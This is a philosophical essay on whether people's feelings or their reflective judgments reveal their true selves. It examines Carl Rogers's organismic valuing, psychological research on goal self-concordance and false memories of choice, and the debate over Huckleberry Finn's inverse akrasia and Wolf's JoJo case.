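The move away from "oughts" puts Rogers at odds with Kant. One of his clients had spent years trying to meet her father's demands, but each one led to another. She had believed that no one would love her unless she was submissive, and she now doubted that anyone would want to love a submissive person. Kant could agree that her father's demands had no authority of their own, since a rule she follows to win his love is heteronomous. But Rogers reports that clients turn against what they "ought to be" whoever set the standard, and Kant would reply that it matters a great deal whether the standard came from her father or from her own reason. If she has promised to drive her father to hospital, she should do so even if the drive does nothing for her development. Rogers's cases give people good reason to distrust oughts they absorbed to keep someone's love, but they don't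 show that all oughts are absorbed this way.

Rogers is closer to Hume in trusting feelings to reveal what matters, and even suggests that they may be "wiser" than a person's mind. Most Humean ways of ranking the student's wants favoured his ambition, but Rogers can say that the student's dislike of chemistry deserved more trust because it came from his own experience, while the ambition survived only because he ignored that experience. A Humean could reply that Rogers gives a student no reason to drop an introjected ambition if the student loves it and doesn't care whether it develops him.

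### Does openness explain too much?

Rogers believes that people who are open to their experience tend to choose well. If someone goes through therapy, trusts their feelings and makes a terrible choice, Rogers can always say they were not open enough. Suppose a man leaves his wife and young children after a year of counselling and says he has never felt more alive. If the only evidence that he wasn't open is that he left, the theory is circular, because no choice could count against it.

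Rogers accepts that open people often face difficult choices and that nothing guarantees a good result, but he thinks they will sense when a course of action isn't enhancing them and correct it. He therefore needn't explain away every bad choice, but his theory is harder to test because he doesn't say how long the correction should take. Some mistakes are also irreversible. And people can correct a mistake this way only if they feel its effects themselves, whereas the man who left may go on feeling wonderful while his children suffer.

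Gendlin offers a better solution. He thinks observers can recognise the process from how a person talks, whatever the person eventually decides. If they judge how open the man is before they know his choice, evidence could show the theory to be wrong. But this doesn't fully solve the problem with the fourth proposition. Rogers includes openness itself and being real about one's feelings among the values that people come to share as they become more open, and it would be surprising if such people did not value these. Finding that they regularly came to care more about other people would be more important.

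### Buber and May on evil

Martin Buber, the Jewish philosopher who wrote *I and Thou*, met Rogers for a public dialogue at the University of Michigan on 18 April 1957. According to *Carl Rogers, Martin Buber, and Relationship* (Woods, 2014), they spent most of it on whether a therapist and client can meet as equals, but they also discussed whether human nature is trustworthy at its deepest level. Rogers said that the deepest part of a person was the part he could most trust to be constructive. Buber answered that the most trustworthy part of a person is bound up with the least trustworthy, like two poles. Anderson and Cissna's edition of the transcript, *The Martin Buber-Carl Rogers Dialogue*, gives this exchange the heading "Human Nature as Positive or Polar".

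A man's stubbornness might keep him caring for a sick wife for ten years and also keep him from forgiving his brother for thirty. If Buber is right, the man won't find a purely kind self by looking deeper, because his loyalty and his grudge come from the same trait. He can still strengthen one side of himself against the other, but he can't work out which side to strengthen just by trying to be truly himself.

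Buber therefore thought that one should not only accept people as they are but also confirm them, which includes seeing what they could become and sometimes helping them against themselves. According to Religion Online's *The Life of Dialogue*, Buber believed one can confirm a person even while opposing him. Rogers replied that accepting someone includes accepting their potential, and that he knew of nothing that helped people change more than complete acceptance. That may be excellent advice for therapists, since people who feel attacked tend to defend themselves. But the stubborn man also has the potential to become more bitter, and Rogers evidently did not mean that potential.

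Rogers often answered fears about human nature with the example of the lion. In his 1961 book, he says that a lion kills when it is hungry but doesn't go on a rampage, and that it feeds and protects its young. He calls it a "constructive and trustworthy member of the species". But male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs of the males they have driven out. Such a lion may have no inner conflict, so harmony among a person's impulses gives little assurance that they will treat others well.

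In a 1982 open letter to Rogers, the American psychologist Rollo May challenged his view that culture was mainly to blame for destructive behaviour. May argued that culture contains evil because the people who make it are capable of evil as well as good. He also recalled that in recordings of client-centred therapy from a Wisconsin research project, the therapists had trouble dealing with their clients' anger and hostility. Kirkus Reviews (1986) summarised the disagreement, a little too simply, as one between believers in human goodness and a man who thought people evil. The reviewer added that each man had built his theory on his own temperament. *The Perils of Autobiography* (Fierro, 2026) gives reason to be wary of such explanations of Rogers's ideas, because they rely heavily on his own later recollections. Even a correct explanation of why Rogers was an optimist would not show that he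 was wrong.

Rogers answered May that he was well aware of human cruelty, but had not known people to choose it when they had the conditions they needed for growth. His experience is limited evidence, because most of his clients had come to him for help, which many cruel people never do. And if May was right about the recordings, therapists who shared Rogers's outlook may have missed some of the hostility that would have counted against their view.

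Rogers's own example of the boy who pulls his sister's hair is the most awkward case for him. Rogers writes that by accepting his parents' judgment, the boy has deserted "the wisdom of his organism". But his organism found the sound of a baby in pain satisfying. The boy later realises in therapy that he enjoyed it and that enjoying it doesn't make him a bad person. He is right, and his parents would have done better to tell him that pulling her hair hurts her than that he was bad. It was still wrong to hurt her, even if he never came to feel that it was.

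### Is growth a standard of value?

Rogers relied on objective values more than he admitted. He suggested that we might think of infants' food choices as objectively sound. He also wrote that a mature person judges an experience by whether it makes him "a richer, more complete, more fully developed person". But people can develop in many directions. A con man may become very good at spotting lonely people and gaining their trust, and find the work absorbing. If this isn't growth, Rogers must think that some capacities are more worth developing than others, or that exploiting people damages the person who does it. His fifth proposition suggests the second answer, but as a claim about what people come to prefer. Even if nearly everyone came to prefer helping others to cheating them, that preference might not be what makes cheating wrong.

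Gendlin tries to avoid choosing a standard by comparing feelings with bodily needs. Hunger is the beginning of a process that food carries forward. Poison would change the stomach too, but it would stop the process. He therefore defines health as the continuation of a living process and illness as its stopping or narrowing, and denies that therapists have to choose what counts as health. The comparison works well for digestion, but his example of voyeurism shows how hard it is to extend. He calls voyeurism a stopped form of sexual contact and claims it can cause prostate trouble, but concedes that if research did not confirm such differences, his disapproval would be "a mere bias". When a process is more complicated than digestion, people can easily mistake their own disapproval for a discovery that the process has stopped.

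Both men acknowledged that they were making a value judgment. Gendlin wrote that choosing this process for oneself and those one cares for is a "value stand", and Rogers called the path his clients took "a value choice", at odds with the goals most people pursue. A theory of which wants should govern action probably has to rely on some such judgment. But because Rogers relies on one, he can't establish the authority of organismic valuing just by observing that it leads to growth.

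Rogers also has a more modest argument that doesn't depend on a theory of growth. If someone can keep wanting something only by ignoring how it feels to pursue it, they have a reason to distrust the want. The student's wish to be a doctor seems to have been like that, so he was right to question it whether or not he would have grown more as an artist. This argument works only if he read his feelings correctly once he stopped ignoring them.

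## Can people recognise their own wants, and do those wants serve them well?

Rogers's student had good reason to act on his dislike of chemistry only if he could recognise it as his own and acting on such wants tends to do people good. Psychologists have tested both conditions, mostly in separate lines of research. A person can meet one without the other, for example by knowing exactly what he wants and ruining himself to get it, or by thriving in a career he wrongly believes he chose for himself.

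### Remembering choices one never made

Psychologists can produce a small version of the student's mistake in an experiment. People sometimes misremember a goal someone else gave them as one they chose, which researchers call false self-ascription. Nicola Baumann and Julius Kuhl reported it for assigned tasks in 2003. Thakur and Baumann (2024), in *Mindfully missing myself*, used it to test whether mindfulness (paying attention to present experience without judging it) keeps people in touch with themselves.

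In the second of the paper's two studies, 108 people with an average age of 28 took part online. They listened to a four-minute recording that told them to relive an encounter with someone threatening. They then saw 48 goals, half of them intrinsic and half extrinsic. Psychologists think intrinsic goals, such as friendship, health or helping a community, satisfy people's needs directly. Extrinsic goals, such as wealth, popularity or good looks, depend more on other people's reactions. An asterisk marked half of each kind as recommended by experts, supposedly because these goals suited the participant's personality. Participants read each goal aloud and pressed a key to confirm whether the experts had recommended it. Next, they chose half of the goals for themselves. This left six intrinsic and six extrinsic goals that the experts had recommended but the participant had not chosen.

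After a five-minute exercise, participants had to say which goals they had chosen. On average, they wrongly claimed to have chosen 46.45% of the six intrinsic goals that experts had only recommended, and 32.87% of the six extrinsic ones. The whole session lasted roughly 45 minutes.

Some of these errors may be ordinary forgetting. Anyone who has just read 48 goals aloud will lose track of a few, and may assume they picked the ones they like. The measure doesn't subtract the rate at which people wrongly claimed goals that nobody had recommended, so it can't show how much of the confusion came from the experts' recommendations. But it shows that people can feel they chose a goal when they didn't.

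### Does looking inward help?

In the five-minute exercise, some participants followed a recording that told them to attend to their breathing, and the rest read a textbook passage about attention. Thakur and Baumann expected the effect of the breathing exercise to depend on how well people can calm themselves after something upsetting. They call people who get stuck in their worries "state-oriented" and people who recover easily "action-oriented". The table gives the percentage of recommended goals that each group wrongly remembered choosing.

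| Group | Intrinsic goals | Extrinsic goals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-oriented, reading | 46.30 | 30.25 | 16.05 |
| State-oriented, mindfulness | 43.59 | 39.74 | 3.85 |
| Action-oriented, reading | 42.00 | 32.67 | 9.33 |
| Action-oriented, mindfulness | 52.78 | 29.44 | 23.33 |

Thakur and Baumann treat a large difference as healthy because it means people mainly adopt the goals that suit their needs. After the mindfulness exercise, the difference was significantly smaller among state-oriented people than among action-oriented people. After the reading, the two groups did not differ significantly. They conclude that mindfulness alienated state-oriented people from themselves.

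The evidence for that conclusion is weak because the paper reports no test of the most important comparison, between state-oriented people who did the exercise and those who read instead. Their differences were 3.85 and 16.05 points, respectively. With roughly 25 people in each group and a lot of variation among them, a gap of that size could well be due to chance.

By the paper's standard, a participant with a perfect memory would also count as more alienated from herself than the average person in any of the four groups. She would never claim a goal she hadn't chosen, so she would score zero on both kinds of goal, with no difference between them. The standard makes sense only if intrinsic goals already belong to people's true selves, which is part of what the experiment might have helped to find out.

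The paper's first study avoided this problem by asking 126 people to rate how attractive they found 12 Chinese symbols, and then to rate them again. If people know what they like, their ratings should stay much the same. Among state-oriented people, the correlation between earlier and later ratings fell from .75 to .63 after the mindfulness exercise, but barely changed among those who read instead (.62 to .61). However, the mindfulness group fell to about the reading group's level, so it may have started unusually high. The direct comparison between the two groups was just short of statistical significance (p = .084). Action-oriented people also became less consistent after reading, which the hypothesis did not predict.

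In an earlier paper, Baumann, Kaufmann and Rosing found that a 90-minute mindfulness training made state-oriented people more likely to claim extrinsic goals that an expert had recommended. The pattern has therefore appeared in two papers, though Baumann worked on both. It is reasonable to believe that mindfulness doesn't help everyone know what they want, but less certain that it makes some people worse at knowing.

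Five minutes of attending to one's breath is also a poor substitute for the therapy Rogers and Gendlin described. Most participants had no experience of mindfulness, and Thakur and Baumann suggest that long practice might teach state-oriented people to manage their feelings better. They also note that such people benefit from social support, even imagined support, as Rogers might have expected.

Still, the false memories are a problem for anyone who tries to work out what they want by introspection. A woman who strongly feels that she chose to become a lawyer may be right, but she would probably feel the same way if her mother had chosen for her. She could also look for evidence that doesn't depend on this feeling, such as when she first mentioned law, who was pleased, and which parts of the work she does without anyone asking. The medical student had evidence like this in his chemistry results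 long before he understood it.

### What the infants ate

People can also recognise a want correctly and find that it is bad for them. Rogers's evidence that human beings start out with trustworthy wants included an experiment on infants' diets by Clara Davis, a Chicago paediatrician. *The Long Fox Memorial Lecture* (Nixon, 1930) summarises her first report, published in 1928. Davis let three newly weaned infants choose everything they ate, two for six months and the third for a year. A nurse sat by with a tray of dishes and offered a spoonful only when the infant reached for a dish or pointed at it.

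The infants ate erratically. One might eat seven eggs at one meal and none at another, and daily milk consumption ranged from 11 to 48 ounces. They also ate certain foods in waves, which Davis called "jags". Yet their growth, bones, muscles and general vigour were at least as good as the best results from the diets doctors usually prescribed.

By 1939, Davis had reported on 15 children, who were between six and eleven months old when they started. No two ate the same diet, and by her account all were healthy. She suspected that some innate mechanism balanced their diets.

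But every food on the list was simple and natural. Nixon describes the foods as unmixed, unseasoned and at most plainly cooked. An infant who pointed at dishes at random would have eaten a mix of meat, eggs, fruit, grains and vegetables, and might have grown just as well. Davis recognised this problem and called the food list the experiment's "trick". According to The Last Word on Nothing's *Here's What Happened When a Doctor Fed Infants Whatever They Wanted* (2016), she had hoped to offer newly weaned infants natural and processed foods side by side, but the Depression ended the plan.

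The menu doesn't explain everything, because an infant could have eaten only meat and gone short of vitamin C. The Last Word on Nothing points out that none did, though a liking for variety would be enough to keep most children from doing so. One infant with rickets took cod liver oil, though irregularly, but a single case is weak evidence that infants can treat their own illnesses. Davis published detailed figures for only the first three infants, and her full records seem to be lost. Later studies that confirmed her findings were shorter and smaller, according to *Take One More Bite for Me*, an article on her work.

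One of the later studies shows how easily data can seem to support an innate mechanism. In *The Variability of Young Children's Energy Intake*, Birch, Johnson and colleagues (1991) measured everything that 15 children aged two to five ate on six days. The variation in each child's intake, as a percentage of the child's average, was 33.6% for individual meals but only 10.4% for whole days. They concluded that children who eat a lot at one meal make up for it by eating less at the next.

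In *Does children's energy intake at one meal influence their intake at subsequent meals?*, Hanley and Hutcheon (2010) replied that daily totals would vary less than meals even if children didn't adjust at all, because large and small meals partly cancel out by chance. The children had six meals and snacks a day. If these were independent and equal in size on average, the variation in the daily total would be 33.6% divided by the square root of six, or about 13.7%. Chance would therefore account for most of the apparent self-regulation. The observed variation was 10.4%, so the children may have adjusted somewhat, but far less than the original figures suggest. The original study also measured how much children ate, so it provides little evidence about whether they choose the right foods.

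Davis's results give Rogers some support, but only for choices among good options. Rogers's own theory implies that many people don't face such a choice. The medical student's desire for his parents' love may have been healthy, but it still led him towards a career that didn't suit him.

### Do people change their minds for the better?

The American psychologist Kennon Sheldon and his colleagues Jamie Arndt and Linda Houser-Marko tested Rogers's idea in *In Search of the Organismic Valuing Process* (2003). In three studies, adults rated various goals and later rated them again. If people have an organismic valuing process, their second ratings should tend to be better than their first. The ratings did tend to shift towards intrinsic goals relative to extrinsic ones.

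This is a fairer test than Rogers's clinical impressions, because the researchers specified which changes would count as improvements. A shift in the ratings towards money and fame would have counted against the theory. In contrast, *Revisiting the Organismic Valuing Process Theory of Personal Growth* (Maurer and Daukantaitė, 2020) follows Rogers in attributing habits that harm well-being to conditions of worth, which again makes the theory hard to refute. The paper cites research in which adolescents said that they hid their true selves when their parents' support was conditional. That is good evidence that conditional approval affects how young people behave, but it doesn't show that conditional approval causes every harmful habit, since some people gamble because they enjoy it.

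A change in ratings is also a modest improvement, because someone can decide that friendship matters more than money and still work every weekend. People may also give answers that sound better when they have had time to think. And the researchers, like Davis, supplied the list of options. People who give friendship more weight when they see it on a list may not do so in an office where everyone talks about bonuses.

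### Why people pursue their goals

Sheldon's research draws on self-determination theory, which the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. Deci and Ryan (2000) hold that people have three basic psychological needs, for competence, relatedness and autonomy, and that these help explain what goals people pursue and why. Relatedness means closeness to other people, and autonomy means acting willingly, which people can do even when they depend on others.

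The theory places people's reasons for acting on a scale that runs from outside pressure to full acceptance. Suppose a girl practises the piano. Her motivation is external if she does it because her parents pay her, introjected if she would feel guilty about stopping, identified if she thinks that playing well is worthwhile, and integrated if this belief also fits with her other values and the life she wants. All four differ from intrinsic motivation, in which she practises because she enjoys it. A motive can therefore start outside a person and become more fully theirs. Gendlin believed the same about values that people take on trust.

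Researchers measure where a goal falls by asking people about their reasons for pursuing it. *Study Sheldon et al. (2002)*, in the World Database of Happiness, describes a study in which 90 psychology students each named six goals for the coming semester. They rated from 1 to 9 how far they would pursue each goal for external, introjected, identified and intrinsic reasons. Researchers usually add the last two ratings and subtract the first two. A student who rates her reasons for learning Spanish as 2, 3, 8 and 7, in that order, gets (8 + 7) − (2 + 3) = 10. Sheldon calls goals with high scores "self-concordant".

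*Living well* (Heblich, Terzidis and colleagues, 2023) reviews research showing that people with more self-concordant goals tend to make faster progress towards them and to have more of their psychological needs met. Earlier work suggested that such people progress faster because they keep trying for longer. A later study found instead that pursuing the goal felt easier and more natural to them. A 2024 paper by Riddell and colleagues, listed in Self-Determination Theory's research list *Goals Values and Aspirations*, again attributes their progress to conscious effort. Both explanations could be right, since someone who loves Spanish may study it for longer and also find the studying easier.

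The self-concordance score depends on people knowing why they do things, and the experiments on false memories give reason to doubt that they do. Before his counselling, Rogers's student would probably have rated his reasons for studying medicine as highly identified and hardly introjected, and so got an excellent score for an ambition he later decided wasn't his. If many people make his mistake, the scores partly measure how people like to explain their goals.

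Heblich and colleagues tested many of the theory's claims together on 6,705 people who filled in an online questionnaire about their values. People with autonomous goals and intrinsic values tended to have more of their needs met and greater well-being. So did people who were more mindful and clearer about their values, and the links were strongest for these two characteristics. But each person answered only once, so the study can't show what caused what. People who are already happy may find it easier to be mindful and to feel that their goals are their own.

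Some of the links are also less informative than they look. The paper measured need satisfaction with parts of a questionnaire designed to measure psychological well-being, so the two were likely to be related. The mindfulness data were all self-reported. Thakur and Baumann argue that mindfulness often looks good in self-report studies, but that its effects on the self can look different when researchers measure preferences or memory.

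Self-concordance also doesn't favour wants over reason. A woman who visits a lonely neighbour every Sunday, without much enjoyment, because she is convinced that people ought to look after one another, would rate identified reasons highly. That would raise her self-concordance score, and Kant could hardly object. Pressure from other people or from her own guilt would lower the score, and both Kant and Rogers distrusted such pressure.

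### Good for the person, but not necessarily more truly theirs

Self-determination theory predicts that intrinsic goals, such as friendship and health, will do more for well-being than extrinsic goals, such as fame, whatever people's reasons for pursuing them. This is because intrinsic goals satisfy needs more directly. The evidence on whether the prediction holds everywhere is mixed. *Studying Motivation in ADHD* reports that research has confirmed it in different cultures. Heblich and colleagues, who discuss values rather than goals, say that the links between values and well-being are often weak and inconsistent across cultures, though most cultures show a tendency in the expected direction. Their own study does little to settle this, because all participants answered in English or German.

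The way values are classified may be part of the trouble. Heblich and colleagues count hedonism among the growth-oriented values and conformity among the self-protecting ones. Someone may defer to his grandparents because he fears an argument, or because he has thought about family life and believes the old deserve respect. In the second case, treating his conformity as merely self-protective seems wrong.

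The most useful finding for the question of the true self comes from *Studying Motivation in ADHD*, which reports that extrinsic goals are associated with lower well-being even when the person and those around them seem to endorse those goals. Suppose a man has wanted to be rich since he was ten. He has thought hard about it, and nobody ever made their love depend on it. If the finding applies to him, he would probably be happier if he cared less about money and more about his friends. That is a good reason to tell him so, but it doesn't show that he doesn't really want to be rich.

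Rogers expected the goals that are truly a person's own to match the goals that are good for them, at least once the person was open to experience. Research on goals doesn't show this, because researchers usually judge goals by their effect on well-being and seldom have an independent way to tell which goals are a person's own. If an intrinsic goal such as friendship makes someone happier, this may be because it expresses who they are, or because nearly everyone is happier with friends.

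Greater well-being doesn't make a goal morally good either. Intrinsic goals include contributing to a community, so they overlap with most people's idea of a good life, but a man can enjoy his health and friendships while refusing to speak to his brother. Meeting some obligations also makes people less happy. A woman who spends four years caring for a father with dementia may lose sleep, friends and most of her plans. If she ends up with lower well-being than a sister who stayed away, the sister didn't necessarily make the better choice.

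## Can acting against one's own judgment express who one is?

Rogers's student was probably better off for failing at something he thought he wanted. In Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck fails to do what he believes is his duty, and most readers think better of him for it.

Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with his friend Jim, who is escaping from slavery. In rural Missouri, where Huck grew up, people treat owning a slave like owning anything else. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck starts to feel that he is robbing Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. Jim says he will save up to buy his wife and children, and will steal the children if he can't buy them. Huck is horrified. He decides to go ashore and report Jim, and immediately feels "light as a feather". But as he paddles off, Jim calls out that Huck is the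 best friend he has ever had. Two men hunting for runaway slaves then ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white. He tries to tell them the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white. To stop them from checking, he leads them to believe the man is his father and has smallpox. He returns to the raft feeling low and believing he has done wrong.

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) points out that all of Huck's reasons in this episode favor turning Jim in. Huck has principles and arguments for doing so, including that Miss Watson has done nothing to deserve losing Jim. When Jim thanks him, Huck feels sick and starts to paddle more slowly. It never occurs to him that friendship gives Jim a claim on him, or that nobody can own a person. Bennett regards sympathy as a feeling for someone in trouble, not a judgment about what to do, so he thinks Huck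 does the right thing out of weakness of will. According to a reply, *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), this account makes Huck's kindness a victory of irrationality over reason, even if a welcome one.

In most examples of akrasia, the person's judgment is sensible. The teacher should grade her papers, and the unwilling addict is right that the drug is bad for him. It is much easier in these cases than in Huck's to believe that the judgment is the real person and the desire is foreign to them.

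### The whole self

Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, call Huck's case inverse akrasia. He acts against his best judgment, as in ordinary akrasia, but the act is right and the judgment is wrong. They think such cases defeat theories like Frankfurt's and Watson's, which place the self in higher-order volitions or considered values. If Huck's real self wanted to turn Jim in, he would deserve no more credit for saving him than if he had fainted before he could answer the slave hunters. But in a passage that Holton quotes in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Arpaly and Schroeder observe that readers see the rescue as a sign that Huck is good, rather than as an accidental good deed by a bad boy.

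Arpaly and Schroeder propose an alternative, the whole-self view, in which no single faculty is the self. They hold that how much praise or blame someone deserves for an act depends on how well the beliefs and desires behind it are integrated into their whole personality. Attitudes are well integrated if they are deep and don't conflict with the person's other deep attitudes. Appetites can meet both conditions just as well as principles can.

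Huck's concern for Jim is deep. It has grown over their long journey together and fits his wide sympathies. It conflicts with his belief that helping a runaway slave is theft, but Bennett notes that nobody taught Huck any principles in his earliest years, so this belief may not be especially deep. On the whole-self view, then, Huck deserves a good deal of credit.

The teacher who watches another episode instead of marking papers deserves only a little blame, because her wish to watch is shallow and conflicts with her love of teaching. If she had ignored the papers because she had despised her pupils for years, she would deserve more blame for doing the same thing.

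The view explains why praise and blame come in degrees, but its two conditions can be hard to combine. The man at his brother's wedding has a deep resentment, but he may love their mother, whom his speech would hurt, just as deeply. It is unclear how much this conflict should reduce his blame. The view also seems to imply that a boy who had always hated slavery and lied to the slave hunters without a qualm would deserve more credit than Huck. Some readers will think this boy deserves less, because he had less to overcome.

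In her later book *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Arpaly puts less weight on how an act fits the rest of the person. She argues that people deserve praise when they respond to the features of a situation that make an act right, whether or not they realise they are doing so. She compares a person with moral concern to someone who cares about a clean house and is therefore quicker to notice dust on the windowsill. On this account, Huck deserves praise because he responds to Jim as a person and a friend, even though he thinks he is behaving badly.

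### Did Huck know better than he thought?

Someone who places the self in reflective judgment can reply that Huck's feeling was a response to reasons he couldn't put into words. Twain had a similar experience when he was ten, when he saw a man kill a slave by throwing a lump of iron ore at him for doing something awkwardly. Twain believed the man had a right to do it, but it seemed "somehow wrong", and he could not have explained why.

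Holton argues that Huck was not akratic, because he had no settled judgment to act against. When Twain read the episode aloud on a tour that began in 1895, he added a line in which Huck, paddling away from Jim, can't tell "whether I was doing right or doing wrong". Holton thinks that sympathy produces moral beliefs much as seeing something produces the belief that it is there. People can resist such a belief. Someone who has measured the two lines in an optical illusion knows that they are equal, even though they still look unequal. If Holton is right, Huck could hardly have felt as he did about Jim while being wholly convinced that he should betray him.

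Twain's extra line is good evidence of how he understood Huck, but he wrote it about ten years after the novel. In the novel, Huck says when he gets back to the raft that he "knowed very well" he had done wrong. Holton suggests Huck may mean only that his conscience calls it wrong. That is possible, but the plainer reading is that Huck believes he did wrong.

Arpaly says her argument doesn't depend on whether she has read Twain correctly. Holton thinks it matters, because philosophers need a realistic example, and he rejects the other two that Arpaly and Schroeder offer. One is Neoptolemus, a young warrior in a play by Sophocles, who tricks a man out of his bow and later gives it back. The other is Oskar Schindler, the German businessman who saved many of his Jewish workers. Holton argues that both men knew that what they were doing was honourable or morally required. He accepts that people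 often do the right thing against their own mistaken judgment, but he doubts that they often do it for moral reasons without any idea that those reasons are moving them.

Even if Holton is right that Huck had no settled judgment when he lied to the slave hunters, theories that place the self in reflective judgment still can't explain why he deserves credit for the lie, because it didn't come from his judgment. Their defenders could count his feeling as an unspoken judgment, but Huck had concluded on reflection that he should ignore that feeling, so his real self would then include something he had rejected.

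The philosopher Zoë Johnson King, as Holton describes her view, argues that people who have no idea they are doing something do it only by accident, and so earn no credit for it. On this view, if Huck had no idea that he was acting rightly, he was just lucky. Holton replies with the example of cyclists, who begin a turn by briefly steering the wrong way. Most don't know they do this, but they do it reliably and not by accident. He doesn't think Huck is much like a cyclist, since Huck notices what he is doing and worries about it. Still, the example shows that people can do something skilfully without being able to describe it correctly.

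A more promising reply is that Huck deserves credit but doesn't govern himself. A reviewer of *Unprincipled Virtue* in *Metapsychology* imagines Huck saying that he doesn't even want to be nice to Jim and just can't help it. Arpaly denies that responsibility requires governing oneself by deliberation, so she can accept this description and still praise him. Bratman could accept it too, because his account of policies is mainly about what it takes to direct one's own life, and Huck was plainly not directing his when the words wouldn't come. But anyone who gives this reply can no longer call a motive alien to a person just because that person judges that they shouldn't act on it.

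### The Huck who turns Jim in

Huck's case may suggest that the real self is what a person cares about, whatever they think they ought to do. Rudy-Hiller tests this idea in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* by imagining a different ending, in which Huck has the same feelings for Jim but overcomes them and turns him in. Rudy-Hiller calls this inverse enkrasia. An enkratic person acts on their judgment despite feeling pulled the other way, and in the inverse case that judgment is wrong and goes against what they most deeply care about.

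He argues mainly against the philosopher Chandra Sripada, who thinks that a person's deep self consists of their cares. For Sripada, someone who cares about a thing wants it for its own sake, is committed to going on wanting it, tends to judge it favourably and has feelings that depend on how it fares. Sripada also holds that people can be wrong about what they care about, and that they are responsible for an action only if one of their cares helped to bring it about.

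Rudy-Hiller thinks this implies that a Huck who betrayed Jim would not be to blame, because the betrayal would come from a belief he had absorbed from his society and not from anything he cared about. He gives two more examples. A man with a puritanical upbringing wrongly thinks he cares about sexual propriety, and he rudely rejects an acquaintance's gentle advances. A naturally generous young fan of Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness as a virtue, forces herself to scornfully refuse a charity's request for volunteers. All three seem blameworthy, although none is acting on what they really care about.

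Defenders of Sripada can reply that Huck must care at least a little about slavery, or he wouldn't have acted on his belief. Rudy-Hiller answers that a norm can influence someone who doesn't care about it. A person might keep kosher strictly from childhood and then realise that the rules mean nothing to them.

Sripada's defenders can also look for another care behind the betrayal, such as respect for property. Rudy-Hiller objects that this makes it too easy to find a care behind any act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict presumably cares about pleasure, so his drug-taking would express his deep self too, which Sripada wants to deny. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that Huck's belief is unconnected to his cares. Twain's Huck feels sorry for Miss Watson, and anyone who felt guilty enough about her to betray a friend would probably care about her to some extent. The Rand fan is a clearer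 example of a belief unconnected to cares, because she may only be trying to live up to a theory.

Reis-Dennis gives the example of Blackout Bill, a student who drinks himself almost to the point of alcohol poisoning and shocks his friends with a racist and sexist rant. This example doesn't depend on finding a belief unsupported by anything the person cares about. Bill's friends may accept that the rant doesn't reflect his stable character and still be right to feel hurt and angry. Reis-Dennis concludes that a person can deserve blame for an act that reveals nothing important about them, not even ill will. Rudy-Hiller doesn't go that far. He thinks Huck would deserve blame for betraying Jim because the betrayal would show ill will, even if only on that one occasion.

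The whole-self view handles these cases better than Sripada's does. Huck's belief about slavery is part of his whole personality even if it isn't one of his cares. If he acted on it, he would deserve some blame, but less than a committed slaveholder, because the belief is fairly shallow and conflicts with his deep attachment to Jim. Rudy-Hiller also thinks his three characters may be less blameworthy than wholehearted racists, puritans and egoists. But he would still object to measuring blame by how much of the self an act expresses, since Huck would harm Jim just as much as a slaveholder would.

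### JoJo

It can also be unclear how much a person is to blame for an act that comes from their whole character. Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, imagines JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo spends his childhood at his father's side and comes to share his values. As an adult, he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. When he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he answers with a resounding yes.

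Frankfurt and Watson would have to count JoJo's cruelty as his own, since he wants to be cruel and values it. The whole-self view implies the same, because his cruelty is deep and nothing in him seems to oppose it. But Wolf doubts that he is responsible, since perhaps nobody with his childhood could have turned out differently. She argues that responsibility also requires the deep self to be sane, meaning able to tell right from wrong. She doesn't require people to have created their own characters, which no one could do. She thinks that slaveholders, Nazis and male chauvinists whose societies misled them may also have been less than fully responsible.

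Wolf's condition also affects Rudy-Hiller's argument. Rudy-Hiller describes the Huck who turns in Jim as a competent moral agent, but Wolf could reply that a boy from a slave-owning society may not have been fully competent to judge slavery. Still, the original Huck could at least respond to Jim as a person, so he had a better chance of learning that slavery was wrong than JoJo had of learning that torture was.

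Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, doubted that most people share Wolf's verdict, because their students accepted it only after a lot of coaching. They gave each of three groups of 30 students a different version of the story and asked how blameworthy JoJo was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

| What students read about JoJo | Average blame |
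|---|---|
| Nothing about his childhood | 5.8 |
| His father raised him in a country cut off from the outside world | 4.77 |
| The same childhood, then a year abroad at 21, where he saw leaders treat people well | 4.93 |

Students who read about JoJo's isolated childhood blamed him significantly less than students who did not, but every one of them blamed him to some degree. The year abroad made no significant difference, which surprised Faraci and Shoemaker.

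That result could support Wolf, because if people excuse JoJo just as much after he has seen a better way to rule, they may think he is unable to learn from it. Faraci and Shoemaker reply that someone can fail to know that torture is wrong without being unable to know it. They suggest that people blame JoJo because he should have noticed that torture is wrong, but blame him less because noticing would have been hard. They also suspect that their groups were too small to detect an effect of the year abroad. The averages can't settle what JoJo deserves, but Wolf's argument relies on readers agreeing that he isn't responsible, and these students mostly didn't.

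Faraci and Shoemaker also propose that JoJo's acts may be less fully his own because of his upbringing. This seems the wrong explanation for the lower scores, because JoJo's cruelty is as much a part of him as anything could be. His childhood makes it less fair to blame him for being cruel, but the cruelty is still his. There is also some doubt about how far to trust such verdicts, because Faraci and Shoemaker report in *Good Selves, True Selves* that moral ignorance from a deprived childhood affects judgments of blame and praise differently.

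### What Huck could have known

Huck's lie to the slave hunters was his own act and deserved praise, though he thought it was wrong. If he had turned Jim in, that would have been his own act too, and he would have deserved at least some blame. But telling him this would not have helped him decide what to do, because he would first have needed to know which act was right.

Suppose a landlord believes he should let his flat to the first suitable applicant, which turns out to be a family of another religion. He means to phone and offer them the flat, but he feels uneasy, can't say why, and finds himself telling them that someone else has taken it. Like Huck, he has lied because of a feeling that he can't justify and that goes against his principles. His unease may also be as deep as Huck's friendship and fit as well with the rest of his character. On the whole-self view, that would make the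 landlord more blameworthy and Huck more praiseworthy, so neither can tell from the depth of his feeling whether he deserves praise or blame.

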